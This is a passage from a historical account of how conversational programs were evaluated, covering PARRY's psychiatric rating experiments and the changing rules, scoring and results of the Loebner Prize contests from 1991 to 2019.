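| Organic brain syndrome | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | No |

PARRY scored between the patients and the random version on the first three scales. Colby and Hilf wrote that it therefore performed "significantly better than the random version" on them. Their figures support this for thought disorder and bizarreness, but not for noncomprehension, where a gap as large as theirs would occur by chance about one time in six.

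That exception is awkward because PARRY's rules existed to connect its replies with what the interviewer had typed, and the noncomprehension scale most directly measured whether they did. The experiment failed to show that PARRY seemed to understand language any better than a program with no understanding. This does not show that the rules were useless, since only 25 psychiatrists rated the random version on this scale, and they had only two interviews with it to judge from.

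The random version understood nothing, yet psychiatrists gave it only 2.8 out of 9 for failing to understand, and 5.9 for thought disorder. They probably took replies that missed the question as a symptom and scored them as thought disorder. A computer scientist might have given the higher score to failing to understand. Replacing the question "which is the machine?" with a set of scales didn't stop judges from making clinical sense of a program's mistakes, but it did let those mistakes show up in the ratings.

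### Measuring a small improvement

By 1974 Colby's group had a new version, PARRY2, and tested it with psychiatrists and graduate students. The scale now measured linguistic comprehension, so higher scores were better. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports that the earlier program averaged 5.25 out of 9, PARRY2 5.48, and patients 7.42.

Colby reported the gain as statistically significant, but it was small. The earlier program had been 2.17 points behind the patients, and the new one closed about a tenth of that gap. Catching up would take eight or nine more revisions of this size.

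Judges could not have detected any of this by guessing which one was the machine. They had already done no better than chance when the replies were random, so their accuracy could not fall noticeably as the program improved. A scale that includes the patients' score gives the programmer a target and shows how far the program is from it. That target is sensible because the patients themselves did not score 9.

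Rating a program on scales reveals only the weaknesses that the chosen scales cover. Colby chose qualities that psychiatrists routinely assess, which suited a model of a psychiatric patient. None of the twelve scales measured how much PARRY knew about the world, as critics soon pointed out.

### Three complaints and Colby's replies

By 1974 users had conducted thousands of interviews with PARRY over the ARPA computer network, which linked research centres. In the 1974 paper, Colby answered ten of the criticisms his colleagues, associates and students had made. He accepted more of them than he refuted.

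According to one complaint, PARRY was a conjuring trick because it answered a few questions well and people then assumed it could answer all the others a person could. Colby replied that a model of a paranoid patient has to imitate being paranoid, being a patient and being a person. He thought PARRY did reasonably well at the first two and failed at the third because it knew too little. He was unwilling to fix this by adding facts, since other projects had found that extra facts can make a program worse if its methods for using them stay the same.

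This is a fair defence of PARRY as a model of paranoia. But in making it, Colby also conceded the question of which one was the machine, because that question tests whether the program can pass as a person, and he said PARRY failed at that.

Another objection, which Colby called "weighty", was that PARRY might seem paranoid only because its programmers had written its sentences to sound that way. The theory of humiliation behind the program would then be "excess baggage". Colby answered that a program still needs rules for choosing which sentence to use. He cited the ratings for thought disorder, which were 5.94 for random selection, 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for patients.

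The figures make PARRY look closer to the patients than it was. The patients' score of 2.99 comes from the judges who rated the random version. The judges who rated PARRY gave their patients 2.29, so the gap was 1.49 points, not 0.79.

Even with the right figures, the answer meets only half of the objection. It shows that choosing sentences by some rule works better than choosing them at random, but not that the rule had to include fear, anger and mistrust. A better control would have been a PARRY with the same sentences and keyword searches but without the three emotional levels. If psychiatrists had rated it just as highly, the theory would have been unnecessary. The 1971 comparison of the weak and strong versions comes closest to such a test, but those versions differed in their beliefs about the Mafia as well as in their emotional settings. Colby admitted that the stock sentences were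 one of the program's major shortcomings, and wrote that his group was trying to tie the wording of replies more closely to the theory.

Critics also said that PARRY might have passed its tests because the tests were easy. Colby himself had made this criticism of asking which one was the machine. He defended the dimension ratings as his strongest test because they compared each version both with patients and with the version before it, and he asked readers to suggest something better. He pointed out that most earlier models of the mind had relied on looking plausible. He was right that his group had done more. It had built a broken copy of its own program to find out whether the test could detect the difference, which few programmers of the time would have done.

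Colby had wanted the theory behind PARRY to predict something new about patients, and by 1974 he thought it did. If paranoid thinking is a way to avoid humiliation, people who learn to feel humiliation less intensely should become less paranoid. Therapists could try this with patients. Colby also suggested that students could practise on PARRY before they interviewed real people. He and Hilf had noted in 1973 that checking whether the students learned anything would be enough to test PARRY for that purpose.

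### Weizenbaum's silent typewriter

Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, responded to the PARRY experiment with a parody, which *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) quotes. He announced a model of infantile autism that responds just as an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all", and that runs on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but its logic is sound. If a person says nothing, any silent object will match them perfectly, and the match explains nothing about the person.

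The psychiatrists did no better than chance. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, mentions a common explanation, that paranoid people often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers. He uses the name "PARRY's finesse" for the general trick of giving a program a character whose normal behaviour includes the mistakes it will make. Programmers later used the trick in contests, with other characters.

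Colby's ratings suggest that this explanation is not quite right. The patients averaged only 0.7 out of 9 for failing to understand the interviewer, and 0.5 in the experiment with the random version. They mostly followed the conversation, but the judges were prepared to believe that a paranoid patient might not. That makes the parody a good argument against the machine-question, since random PARRY was nearly as empty as the silent typewriter and judges failed to pick it out. It is a weaker argument against the dimension ratings, because the real patients did talk, and they made sense often enough for psychiatrists to rate random replies as far more disordered than theirs.

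In 1979 Heiser and colleagues published another study in which psychiatrists tried to tell PARRY from a patient. Colby's *Modeling a paranoid mind* (1981) again cites tests in which clinicians failed to distinguish them, and on that basis judges the simulation successful in its outward behaviour. But his own experiment with random PARRY shows that failure to spot the program counts in its favour only if the same judges, under the same conditions, could have spotted a broken one.

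## The first Loebner contest, 1991

Colby had tested a single program to learn how to improve it, whereas the organisers of the Loebner Prize had to choose a winner from six programs by different authors in one afternoon, in front of an audience. Weizenbaum helped write the contest's rules, and Colby entered a program.

### Two conditions and a committee

Hugh Loebner, who manufactured theatre equipment in New York, suggested an annual Turing test to his friend Robert Epstein, a psychologist, in 1985. *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009) includes Epstein's account of what followed. In 1989 Epstein was running the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research institute in Massachusetts, and he set up the contest there. Loebner pledged $100,000 in prize money. Grants from the National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation, which Shieber puts at $80,000, covered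 most of the running costs.

Loebner left the rules to others but set two conditions, which he explains in *why a loebner prize*. The organisers had to hold the contest every year and award the prize if there was at least one entry. He thought regular contests would advance artificial intelligence and measure how far it had come. He also hoped machines would eventually do all human work, and described himself as an "unrepentant utopian" who wanted to see total unemployment.

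A pass-or-fail test might have gone decades without a winner, so the second condition meant the organisers had to find a way of choosing the best program, even if all the programs were bad. The winner in 1991 would receive $1,500 and a bronze medal. The $100,000 would go to the first program to pass a test with no limit on the topic, and the contest would then end.

A committee spent nearly two years planning the contest, starting in January 1990. The historian of science I. Bernard Cohen chaired it first, followed by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The members included Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine, who told The Harvard Crimson shortly before the contest that he didn't think anybody would be fooled. Cohen said he did not expect a computer ever to pass an unrestricted test.

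### Why the committee rejected pairs

The committee considered having each judge talk to one human and one machine, but decided this would be unfair to the entrants. A program paired with a dull human would look better than an equally good program paired with a lively one, and the organisers could not guarantee evenly matched pairs. They also thought it would be hard to rank programs that had competed only against their own human partners.

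Rotating the hidden humans would have removed the unfairness, because every program would have met all of them, but it would have been slow. The organisers planned for ten judges, six programs and four hidden humans. If every judge compared every program with a human, there would be 60 games. Only four could run at once, so the contest would need 15 rounds of two 15-minute conversations each, or seven and a half hours.

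The committee chose a design that needed only two and a half hours of conversation. Ten judges would each spend about 15 minutes at each of ten terminals, moving between them in a scrambled order. The judges knew that at least two terminals were connected to programs and at least two to people, but not the exact numbers.

This arrangement made it easy to compare programs with one another, but it lacked the fixed 50% chance rate of a three-party test. Because the judges did not know how many humans there were, a given number of mistakes is harder to interpret.

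### A ranking and a line

The committee spent months on the scoring. Epstein simulated contests on a computer to see how various rating scales would perform, and the results disappointed him. With help from the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, the organisers settled on something simpler. Each judge would list the terminals in order from least to most human-like, and the program with the best median rank would win. (A program's median rank is the middle of the ranks that the judges give it.)

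A program would pass if its median rank equalled or beat that of at least one hidden human. If three of the humans were convincing and the fourth often seemed like a machine, the program would only have to do as well as the fourth. Adding hidden humans could therefore make the test easier to pass.

Each judge also drew a line through the list to separate the supposed machines from the supposed humans. The organisers wanted the line as a record of which programs had fooled which judges, and it did not affect the prize.

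The judges' temperament, which distorts fooling rates, affects where they draw the line between human and machine but not how they rank the contestants. If a trusting judge and a suspicious one agree on the ranking, the trusting judge will probably still draw the line lower. Newspapers nevertheless reported how many judges each program had fooled. One headline that Shieber cites was "Computer fools half of human panel".

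### One topic per terminal

The committee thought programs would fail almost immediately if judges could ask about anything, so it limited each hidden party to one topic, announced on a card beside the terminal. Programmers chose their own topics, and the committee helped the hidden humans choose theirs. The committee wanted ordinary topics, because a program that was an expert on moon rocks or the cardiovascular system would be too easy to recognise as a machine.

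It was hard to say where a topic ended. If the card said "clothing", a judge who asked what Michael Jordan wore might be asking a fair question about clothes, or sneakily testing whether the other party knew about basketball. Epstein and colleagues report that the organisers were still arguing about the restriction the evening before the contest.

A second rule banned "trickery or guile" and required judges to respond naturally, as they would to another person. Shieber, a referee, describes how the committee and the referees tried to interpret this. One suggestion was to allow anything a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. If the topic was Washington, DC, a judge could ask whether the city had any zoos, but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. Asking whether Washington had many marmosets seemed odd, but asking whether the Washington zoo had many seemed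 all right. One referee wanted to exclude even that question, because it was not strictly about the city.

Shieber argues that limiting the subject of a conversation does not limit the abilities a program needs. A system that handles requests for bank withdrawals has a narrow task, but a program that chats about finance has to make sense of almost anything people bring up. The marmoset example supports his argument, since a program that talks about Washington would need to know something about animals, buildings, food and crime.

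Colby had not told his first judges about the program, so that they would not try to expose it. The Loebner committee told its judges about the programs but asked them not to behave like investigators. This protected the programs from the questions most likely to catch them. After the contest, Shieber asked Joseph Weintraub, who wrote the winning program, how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and seeing whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also forbidden.

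### Choosing the people

The organisers wanted intelligent judges who knew little about computing. They advertised in Boston newspapers for people who could type, without saying what the contest was. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that forty people replied and came for an interview, where they spent a few minutes talking to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached. More than half said ELIZA was a human.

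This suggested that Quine may have been too confident. It also meant that the judges had some experience with a conversational program before the contest, although one of them, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she left the interview unsure whether she had talked to a program or a person. Several judges later told reporters or organisers that the contest programs disappointed them after ELIZA.

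The ten judges were between 19 and 48 years old, and seven were women. They included a car mechanic, a graphic designer, a hypnotist and a teacher. According to Discover (1992), lay judges were preferred because they were unfamiliar with how programs repeat and evade, and so would be less certain that an evasive reply came from a machine. Turing had also wanted judges who were not experts on machines, but in this contest the choice was another way to help the programs.

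The hidden humans had answered the same advertisement. The organisers asked them to talk naturally and not to imitate computers. One of them, Cynthia Clay, was a writer who knew so much about Shakespeare that the interviewers thought she would be ideal.

The committee also had to decide whether programs should send each reply all at once or one character at a time, with typing errors and corrections. Weizenbaum and some others considered imitation typing trivial, but the committee left the choice to the programmers. It planned to have at least one hidden human use each style so that neither would give a program away. Clay's replies appeared all at once.

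### The afternoon of 8 November

The contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston. According to Discover, the museum had advertised more than 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein admitted that few programs had entered beyond the six accepted. About 200 people watched the conversations on large screens while A. K. Dewdney of *Scientific American* provided commentary. The programs ran on computers around the country and communicated by telephone line. The organisers also routed the hidden humans' messages through outside lines, so that a transmission error would not reveal whether a program or a person was replying.

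Three of the computers set up for the hidden humans failed to connect to the judges' terminals. After almost two hours of repairs, the organisers went ahead with two hidden humans instead of four, and eight terminals instead of ten. They had told the judges that there would be at least two humans.

Shieber writes that the conversations were cut from about 15 minutes each to about seven because the press had deadlines. Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, and Seibel says every 14. The times in the published excerpts span 104 minutes, from 1:11 to 2:55. Ten judges sharing eight terminals needed at least ten rounds, and ten seven-minute rounds would have taken only 70 minutes. Either the rounds were longer than Shieber says or there were long gaps between them.

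Most of the programs did badly even when judges asked simple questions. A judge asked the program whose topic was dry martinis what gin was made of, and it replied "I'M NOT SURE." When the judge asked which foods went with a martini, it asked the judge to rephrase the question. The judge typed "Why?" and then asked about food again, and both times the program replied "I REALLY CAN'T SAY. OH WELL."

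Another program played a seven-year-old girl called Lori, whose topic was second grade. When San Martino asked about maths, it replied, "Acts are the way we make changes." It gave the same answer to a question about learning to read. San Martino told Seibel that the programs were recognisable mainly because they repeated answers and ignored questions. A judge could notice both without using trickery or knowing anything about computing.

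Weintraub's program did better. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", and it mixed stock jokes with ELIZA's technique of returning the judge's own words. One judge told it, "I've gotten more intellectual excitement from playing PacMan". When it repeated most of another judge's sentence about the whimsy of poets, the judge asked, "Are you repeating me just for laughs?" The program's reply contained an apology, an admission that it did sometimes repeat itself, and an excuse about a missing electronic organiser.

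### How the judges ranked and classified the parties

Both hidden humans finished ahead of all six programs. Lisette Gozo, who discussed women's clothing, came first and Clay came second. Weintraub's program came third and won the prize, just ahead of Kenneth Colby and Peter Colby's program about romantic relationships. Since no program matched either human's median rank, none passed even the restricted test.

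The judges' lines gave these results:

| Hidden party | Topic | Judges who said "human" (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Lisette Gozo | Women's clothing | 10 |
| Cynthia Clay | Shakespeare's plays | 7 |
| Weintraub's program | Whimsical conversation | 5 |
| The Colbys' program | Problems in romantic relationships | 2 |
| "Lori" | Second-grade school topics | 1 |
| Three other programs | Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk | 0 each |

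The figure for Gozo is based on the assumption that no judge took her for a machine, since no published account mentions one who did. The judges mistook programs for humans in eight of 60 verdicts, or 13%. They correctly identified the hidden humans in 17 of 20 verdicts, or 85%, and were right in 69 of all 80 verdicts.

The judges gave 80 verdicts, 25 of which were "human". If they had assigned those 25 at random, each party would have received about three on average. Weintraub's program received five, not much above three and well below the humans' seven and ten. With only ten judges, a 50% fooling rate has a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%, so the contest gives only a rough estimate of how often the program would fool similar people.

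The judges were right about Weintraub's program only 50% of the time. Turing had predicted that by 2000 judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, so the program met his standard nine years early, but it failed under the committee's rule. Although Turing had not imagined the contest's restricted topics or ban on trick questions, the example shows how much the result depends on the pass mark. Weintraub later advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test.

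Epstein and colleagues say that the winning program may have won "for the wrong reasons". It was the only program that imitated human typing well, while another typed so unconvincingly that judges could identify it from that alone. The winner's persona also excused its mistakes, because people expect irrelevant remarks from a joker. Shieber observes that whimsy is a style of conversation and not really a topic, so nonsense could never show that the program had failed at it. PARRY's supposed paranoia had helped it in a similar way. One contest cannot show whether the typing or the persona mattered more, because the same program had both.

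Epstein and a student, James Pabelico, looked for measurable features of the replies that would predict the judges' rankings. They tried word length, sentence length and several standard formulas for reading difficulty, and none worked. On one formula, which estimates the American school grade needed to read a text, Weintraub's program scored 2, the Colbys' scored 6, and the humans scored 3 and 4.

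### What the audience saw

Seventy-seven audience members also filled in forms. Like the judges, they ranked the two humans highest and Weintraub's program third, but only five of them called that program human, compared with half of the judges. Another five took Clay for a machine. Those who claimed expertise in computer science did not rank the terminals very differently from the rest.

Epstein suggests that the audience did better because its members, unlike the judges, could talk to one another. The audience could also hear Dewdney's commentary and did not have to think of questions while reading the replies. Shieber is probably right that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, but the forms suggest that other spectators could too. The judges may therefore have made mistakes less because they lacked expertise than because they had to work alone and in a hurry.

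The audience ranked the remaining five programs equally on average. The restrictions were meant to give the programs a chance, but the audience still saw no difference between most of them.

### How one mistake could force another

The loss of two hidden humans created a problem with the line between people and programs. Suppose a judge ranks eight parties, two of them human, and puts a program between the two humans. The judge believes that only the top party is a person. The table shows what happens if the line falls after first, second or third place.

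| Place | Who it really is | Line after first place | Line after second place | Line after third place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most human-like) | Human | Called human | Called human | Called human |
| 2 | Program | Called machine | Called human: error | Called human: error |
| 3 | Human | Called machine: error | Called machine: error | Called human |
| 4 to 8 | Programs | Called machines | Called machines | Called machines |
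| Total errors | | 1 | 2 | 1 |

This judge would draw the line after first place and make one error, taking a human for a machine, but the organisers have said to expect at least two humans. The judge therefore moves the line down one place and calls the program human as well, which is a second error. The program receives a vote even though the judge thought it was a machine.

The contest had only two hidden humans instead of the planned four, so any judge who followed the instruction and called one of them a machine had to call a program human. With four, a judge could have mistaken one or two of them for machines and still had two real people above the line.

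Shieber thinks this may explain one or two of the eight errors in the programs' favour. Epstein replied, in a letter that Shieber quotes, that it could have happened in only two cases, and disclosed that two judges had ignored the instruction and called just one party human. Those two judges must each have taken at least one hidden human for a machine. If the judges made only three such mistakes in total, as the published results indicate, then only one was made by a judge who followed the instruction. The instruction therefore forced at most one of the eight errors.

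### The Shakespeare expert

Shieber and Discover both report that three judges took Clay for a machine, while Seibel counts two. In his letter, Epstein mentions two judges who mistook a hidden human for a machine, but in his published article he says three. He also identifies three judges there who ranked Clay below at least one program, so three is probably correct.

One judge reasoned that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Clay often quoted long passages from memory. When a judge asked about Lady Macbeth, she pointed out the hissing "s" sounds in the character's speeches. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play. She named a different one each time to keep herself interested, which confused people watching the screens.

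The committee had ruled out specialist topics for programs because expert answers would sound like a computer's. It then chose Clay as a hidden human for her expertise and gave her a way to send replies that appeared all at once, as a computer's might. The judges had never met her, and some had only a vague idea of what a program could do. Clay was the first party San Martino talked to that day, so San Martino had nothing to compare her with.

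One judge also tested the limits of Clay's topic by asking her why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees behind her worried about whether the question was allowed, she typed "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare. The answer required knowledge of a play, a politician and a newspaper nickname, and no program in the 1991 contest gave one like it.

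## How the Loebner rules changed from 1992 to 2019

After 1991 the Loebner Prize passed from one host to another. Loebner (2003), in *Letters*, wrote that hosts were free to run the contest as they saw fit and that they promptly ignored his suggestions. Over 29 contests the hosts changed the topics, the number of hidden humans, the length of the conversations and the scoring, so winners from different years had often performed different tasks.

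| Contests | How judges met the parties | Time | What judges scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1994 | One at a time, one topic each | 18 minutes each (1993) | Rank order, and human or machine |
| 1995–2002 | One at a time, any topic | About 15 minutes each (2000) | Rank order, with 1 the most human; in 2000 also two ratings |
| 2003 | One at a time, any topic | 5 minutes each | Rating from 0 to 5 |
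| 2004–2007 | A program and a human side by side | Over 20 minutes a pair | 100 points split between the two (2006 rules) |
| 2008–2009 | Side by side | 5 minutes a pair | Human or machine |
| 2010–2018 | Side by side | 25 minutes a pair | Which was the computer, then rank order |
| 2019 | Programs only, in a public exhibition | Four days in all | Votes for the most human-like and the best overall |

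A judge who spends 25 minutes on a pair has about 12 minutes for each party, roughly what judges had in 1991. Judges in 2008 had five minutes per pair, or only two and a half for each party.

### The last restricted contests

The organisers limited each hidden party to one topic until 1994. Education Week's *Human or Machine?* (1994) describes the third contest, in San Diego in December 1993, where the magazine's editor and seven other journalists served as judges. Each judge had two conversations at each of eight terminals, one lasting ten minutes and the other eight. People were responding at five of the terminals and programs at the other three.

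The person whose topic was abortion first claimed to be pro-life, then admitted to being pro-choice and explained, "I love a good argument." Five of the eight judges took this person for a program. But only one judge ranked the person below Joseph Weintraub's program, which won again, this time on the topic "liberal or conservative". At least four judges therefore mistook the person for a program but still ranked that person as more human than the winning program.

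### Any topic, and different judges

In 1995 the organisers dropped what Loebner called the "horrible" rule restricting conversation. Judges could now raise any subject, ask trick questions or type gibberish. Jason Hutchens, who won the 1996 contest, writes in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997) that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years as a result, but he gives no figures. He also mentions that all the 1995 judges worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. The 1991 judges had known little about computing, so the change of judges may explain some of the decline.

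The transcripts show judges using that freedom. One judge asked Weintraub's program who Muddy Waters was, and it answered that a person who drinks only water and walks everywhere will live much longer than he wants to. In 1991 a referee could have disallowed the question unless the terminal's topic was music.

The change also affected which program won. Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with a program designed to answer questions about a single subject. For 1995, when the rules no longer narrowed the conversation, he tried to narrow it by giving his program the persona of a barely literate cleaner who read no newspapers and missed prime-time television because he worked nights. This worked while the judge asked about the cleaner's trouble with his boss, but the program answered other remarks with "Huh?" or "Beats me." Weintraub's program, which had a joke or a question for any occasion, finished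 first.

### Ranking a crowd

Judges still visited the terminals one at a time and ranked them. In 1996 there were five judges, five programs and one hidden human, who wrote about the contest in Salon's *Machine Language* (1997). Each judge ranked the six contestants from 1 (most human) to 6. The writer returned as a judge in 1997, when there was again only one hidden human.

If a judge recognises the only human and puts her first, the other five places only show how the programs ranked against one another. A program that always came second might have been nearly convincing or just the least bad of the five. The 1991 contest had the same problem, but it included more than one human, which gave some idea of how much the humans' ranks varied.

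The 2000 contest, at Dartmouth College, had four hidden humans and six programs. Judges talked to each for about 15 minutes, ranked all ten, and rated them on "responsiveness" and "human quality". According to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), the judges' verdicts were 91% accurate after five minutes and 93% after fifteen. Turing had predicted no more than 70% after five minutes for 2000. The extra ten minutes made little difference, probably because the judges had already recognized the programs. One effective question was what the letter M looks like upside down. But at least one judge mistook three of the four humans for computers.

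LA Weekly reported on a contest with two humans and eight programs in which Robby Garner, who had won twice as a programmer, took part as a human and came eighth, behind six of the programs. Under the 1991 rule, a program passed if it did as well as the least convincing human, so all six would presumably have passed. None of them received more than a bronze medal, so the organisers had evidently dropped that rule.

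In 2003 the University of Surrey tried a rating scale. Nine judges spent five minutes with each of ten programs and two humans and rated each from 0 (a severe system malfunction) to 5 ("definitely human"). ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test* gives the winning program, Jabberwock, an average of 1.928, where 1 meant definitely a machine and 2 probably a machine. The better human scored 3.867. The article describes this as "undecided", the label for 3, though the score is much closer to 4.

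Like Colby's scales, the ratings showed how far the best program trailed a person, here by 1.9 points out of 5. Later hosts dropped the scale.

### A human and a program side by side

Loebner ran the 2004 and 2005 contests himself, in his New York apartment. From 2004 the contest used a three-party test, in which the judge questioned a program and a hidden human at the same time. Shah (2009), who helped organise several of the contests, describes the four from 2004 to 2007 as unrestricted comparisons of this kind, lasting more than twenty minutes.

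The 1991 committee had rejected pairing programs with humans as unfair to any program paired with a lively human. The rules that Loebner Prize (2005) announced for 2006 addressed this by rotating the pairs among four judges, four programs and four humans. Each judge met every program and every human once, but the pairings differed from judge to judge, so that each program was paired with all four humans. This took only 16 conversations of 27 minutes, spread over seven rounds, because there were fewer judges and programs than in 1991.

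After the last round, judges had 20 minutes to reread their transcripts. They then divided 100 points between the two parties in each pair according to how human each seemed. Judges could not split the points evenly or use the same split twice. A program won a comparison if it got 51 points or more, and the program with the most wins took the prize. If programs tied on wins, the organisers converted each judge's points into ranks from 1 to 8 and added up the ranks.

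Counting wins first could produce odd results. In this invented example, the first program is almost as convincing as a person every time, and the second is usually very unconvincing.

| Judge | Points for the consistent program | Points for the erratic program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 5 |
| 2 | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | 47 | 10 |
| 4 | 46 | 3 |
| Total points | 190 | 70 |
| Comparisons won | 0 | 1 |

The erratic program takes the prize with little more than a third of the points.

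In 2010, the program Suzette tied for second place on the judges' scores but won because it was the only program to fool a judge, according to its programmer, Bruce Wilcox, whose account appears in Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010). That judge had been paired with a vague and confusing person, whom Wilcox calls "the human subject from hell", and chose Suzette as the human after a conversation in which its replies had become irritated, angry and then bored.

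In the 2006 announcement, the organisers also called the contest a "restricted conversation", but the restriction applied only to the first line, and judges could discuss anything after that. Every party had to begin by introducing themselves as either a man named John or a woman named Joan. Rollo Carpenter's winning program that year was called Joan. The organisers moved the contest from New York to London after publishing these rules and may have changed other details.

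When the University of Reading hosted the contest in 2008, it used both of Turing's formats. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* explains that judges talked to one party at a time in a preliminary phase and to two at once in the final.

### What a mean rank of 1.5 meant

The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* describes the scoring for the 2011 contest. Each of the four judges had four rounds, with a new program and a new human every time. The judge had to identify the computer after each round and rank the parties at the end of the contest. The judges identified the computer correctly in all 16 rounds, so the rankings decided the bronze medal.

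| Program | Mean rank, adult judges | Mean rank, junior judges |
|---|---|---|
| Rosette | 1.5 | 3.25 |
| Zoe | 2.25 | 2 |
| ChipVivant | 3 | 2.75 |
| Tutor | 3.25 | 2 |

According to Exeter's account, the judges ranked humans as well as programs, but the published figures must leave the humans out. Each column adds up to 10, as it would if four judges gave four programs the places 1 to 4. If the humans had been included and had all come first, the best possible rank for a program would have been 5. Rosette's 1.5 therefore means that judges usually liked it best of the four programs, but it does not measure how close Rosette came to a person. Rose, another of Wilcox's programs, had a perfect mean rank of 1 in 2014 but received only the bronze.

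The junior judges were four school pupils who had ten minutes for each round. Like the adults, they identified the computer every time, but they ranked the adults' favourite last, so their votes alone would have produced a different champion. With only four judges in each group, the difference may be due to chance, or the two groups may have asked different questions.

A scale of 100 appears again in *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* (BBC, 2019), which says that judges used it to score the conversations and that winning programs typically got about 30. The scale may have been introduced after 2014, or judges may have used it as a step towards ranking, as the 2006 rules allowed. The article also says that judges asked every program the same 20 questions, but that happened earlier, when the organisers were choosing the finalists.

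### Letters or whole messages

The hosts also repeatedly changed how replies appeared on the judge's screen. In 1991, programmers could either send whole replies or imitate a typist. In 1993, every reply appeared all at once. Later contests generally showed each letter as it was sent, which let judges watch for pauses and corrections, so programmers had to fake these.

The AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence research that ran the contest from 2014, switched to whole messages in 2017. Artificial Detective's *Turing test 2017 results* (2017), by an entrant, quotes the AISB's reason that programmers could "concentrate on the content of the machine utterances". In the discussion below *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019), Garner recalls that Surrey had already accepted whole messages in 2003, and the University of Reading's *Jabberwacky Transcripts*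 (2008) mention a "message-by-message" system. The change was sensible because imitating human typing may have helped Weintraub win in 1991 and has little to do with holding a conversation.

### Twenty questions before the final

Side-by-side tests took so long that only four programs could take part, but there were often more than ten entries. Under the 2006 rules, the organisers would use a set of test questions to cut a large field to eight. Judges would then question those eight, without human participants for comparison, to choose the four finalists.

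In 2011 the organisers at Exeter asked each of 13 programs the same 20 questions. Some asked for facts or simple reasoning, such as how many letters are in "banana", or who is youngest if Dave is older than Steve and Steve is older than Jane. Others tested memory. The organisers mentioned a friend called Chris who liked football and, three questions later, asked for the name of the friend who liked football.

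The organisers first gave each answer 1 point if it was correct and human-like, 0.5 if it was partly so and 0 if it was neither. This eliminated the four weakest programs. Twelve staff and students then read the remaining nine answers to each question, without knowing which program gave each one, and voted for the four most human-like. Tutor won the last remaining place in the final with 12.30% of the votes, ahead of Mitsuku with 11.84%. If everyone used all their votes, 960 were cast and Mitsuku missed the final by four or five. It later won the contest five times.

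By 2018 the AISB was choosing the finalists by marks alone, from 0 to 2 for each answer, with a maximum of 40. *AISB Loebner Prize 2018 Finalist Selection Transcripts* (Martin, 2018) prints every answer and most of the marks. Tutor came first with 27 and Mitsuku second with 25. A program called Arckon got full marks for replying to "Good afternoon" with "I am a program", and again for explaining that it had no legs because it was a program. Either reply would have ended its chances of passing as human in the final. The markers evidently rewarded relevant answers, whether or not a human would have given them.

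The hardest questions required working out what a pronoun referred to. One described somebody going to the toilet in the middle of a film because "it was too long", and asked what "it" was. Four programs answered that it was the toilet. Only one program, Momo, correctly answered both this question and a similar one about a fox and a chicken. It finished eighth of eleven because it had answered easier questions with proverbs and "shut up".

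Garner complained that the 20 questions had "ruined" the later contests, and another programmer stopped entering because his program was bad at them. Their objections were reasonable, because the questions could eliminate a program that kept up a long, aimless chat before it met a judge, and let through one that could count letters. The organisers also had no human score to compare with. Asking a few people the same questions would have shown whether 27 out of 40 was close to a person's score or far below it.

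### Bronze, silver and gold

Each year the best program won a bronze medal, even if it performed badly, and a cash prize that rose from $1,500 in 1991 to $4,000 in 2011. By the end of 1993, Loebner had ordered 75 bronze medals, enough to last until the 2060s.

The silver medal came with $25,000 and required a program to pass as human in typed conversation. Hosts defined this in different ways. In 2000 the program had to be indistinguishable from a human after five minutes. In 2008 it had to fool at least half the judges in a longer test, according to IOL's *UK university holds AI test*. The 2010 rules, posted by Shah (2009), required it, among other things, to fool more judges than any other program.

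Loebner's 2006 rules awarded the silver medal to a program that beat two different humans in the opinion of two of the four judges. With so few judges, this was a low bar. A program that won only one comparison in five would still have about an 18% chance of winning at least two out of four. If all four finalists were that good and their results were independent, there would be a 55% chance that at least one of them won silver. Nobody ever did, which suggests that the finalists usually won well under one comparison in five.

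The gold medal came with the $100,000 that Loebner had first offered for passing a test with no limit on the topic. After the organisers lifted the limit for everyone, they reserved the gold for a harder test. *The Turing Test 2.0* (Bawagan, 2021) describes it as a test in which the program would also have to deal with music, speech, pictures and video. The organisers never awarded a silver or gold medal.

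### The most human human

The organisers also gave an award, Most Human Human, to the hidden human whom judges found most convincing. The American writer Brian Christian telephoned the organisers to ask if he could take part after hearing that the best program in 2008 had come one vote short of fooling 30% of the judges. He told The Paris Review that the hidden humans in the 2009 contest, in Brighton, were collectively the human "defense" against the machines while also competing with each other for the award.

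Christian decided to prepare. He had noticed that programs often make sense from one line to the next but not over a whole conversation. One had told him it was happily married and later said it was still looking for love. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*, he writes that he filled his replies with personal details and paid as much attention to style as to content. None of the judges took him for a computer, and he won the award.

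Turing had wanted the hidden humans to help the judge, and the prize gave them a reason to do so, which Cynthia Clay hadn't had when she recited Shakespeare in 1991. It also made the test harder for the programs. Suzette won in 2010 because one judge met a confusing person, and it would probably have lost that comparison if the person had been Christian. Win rates in these contests therefore depended partly on how hard the humans tried, and the published results rarely include that information.

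### Bletchley Park and Swansea

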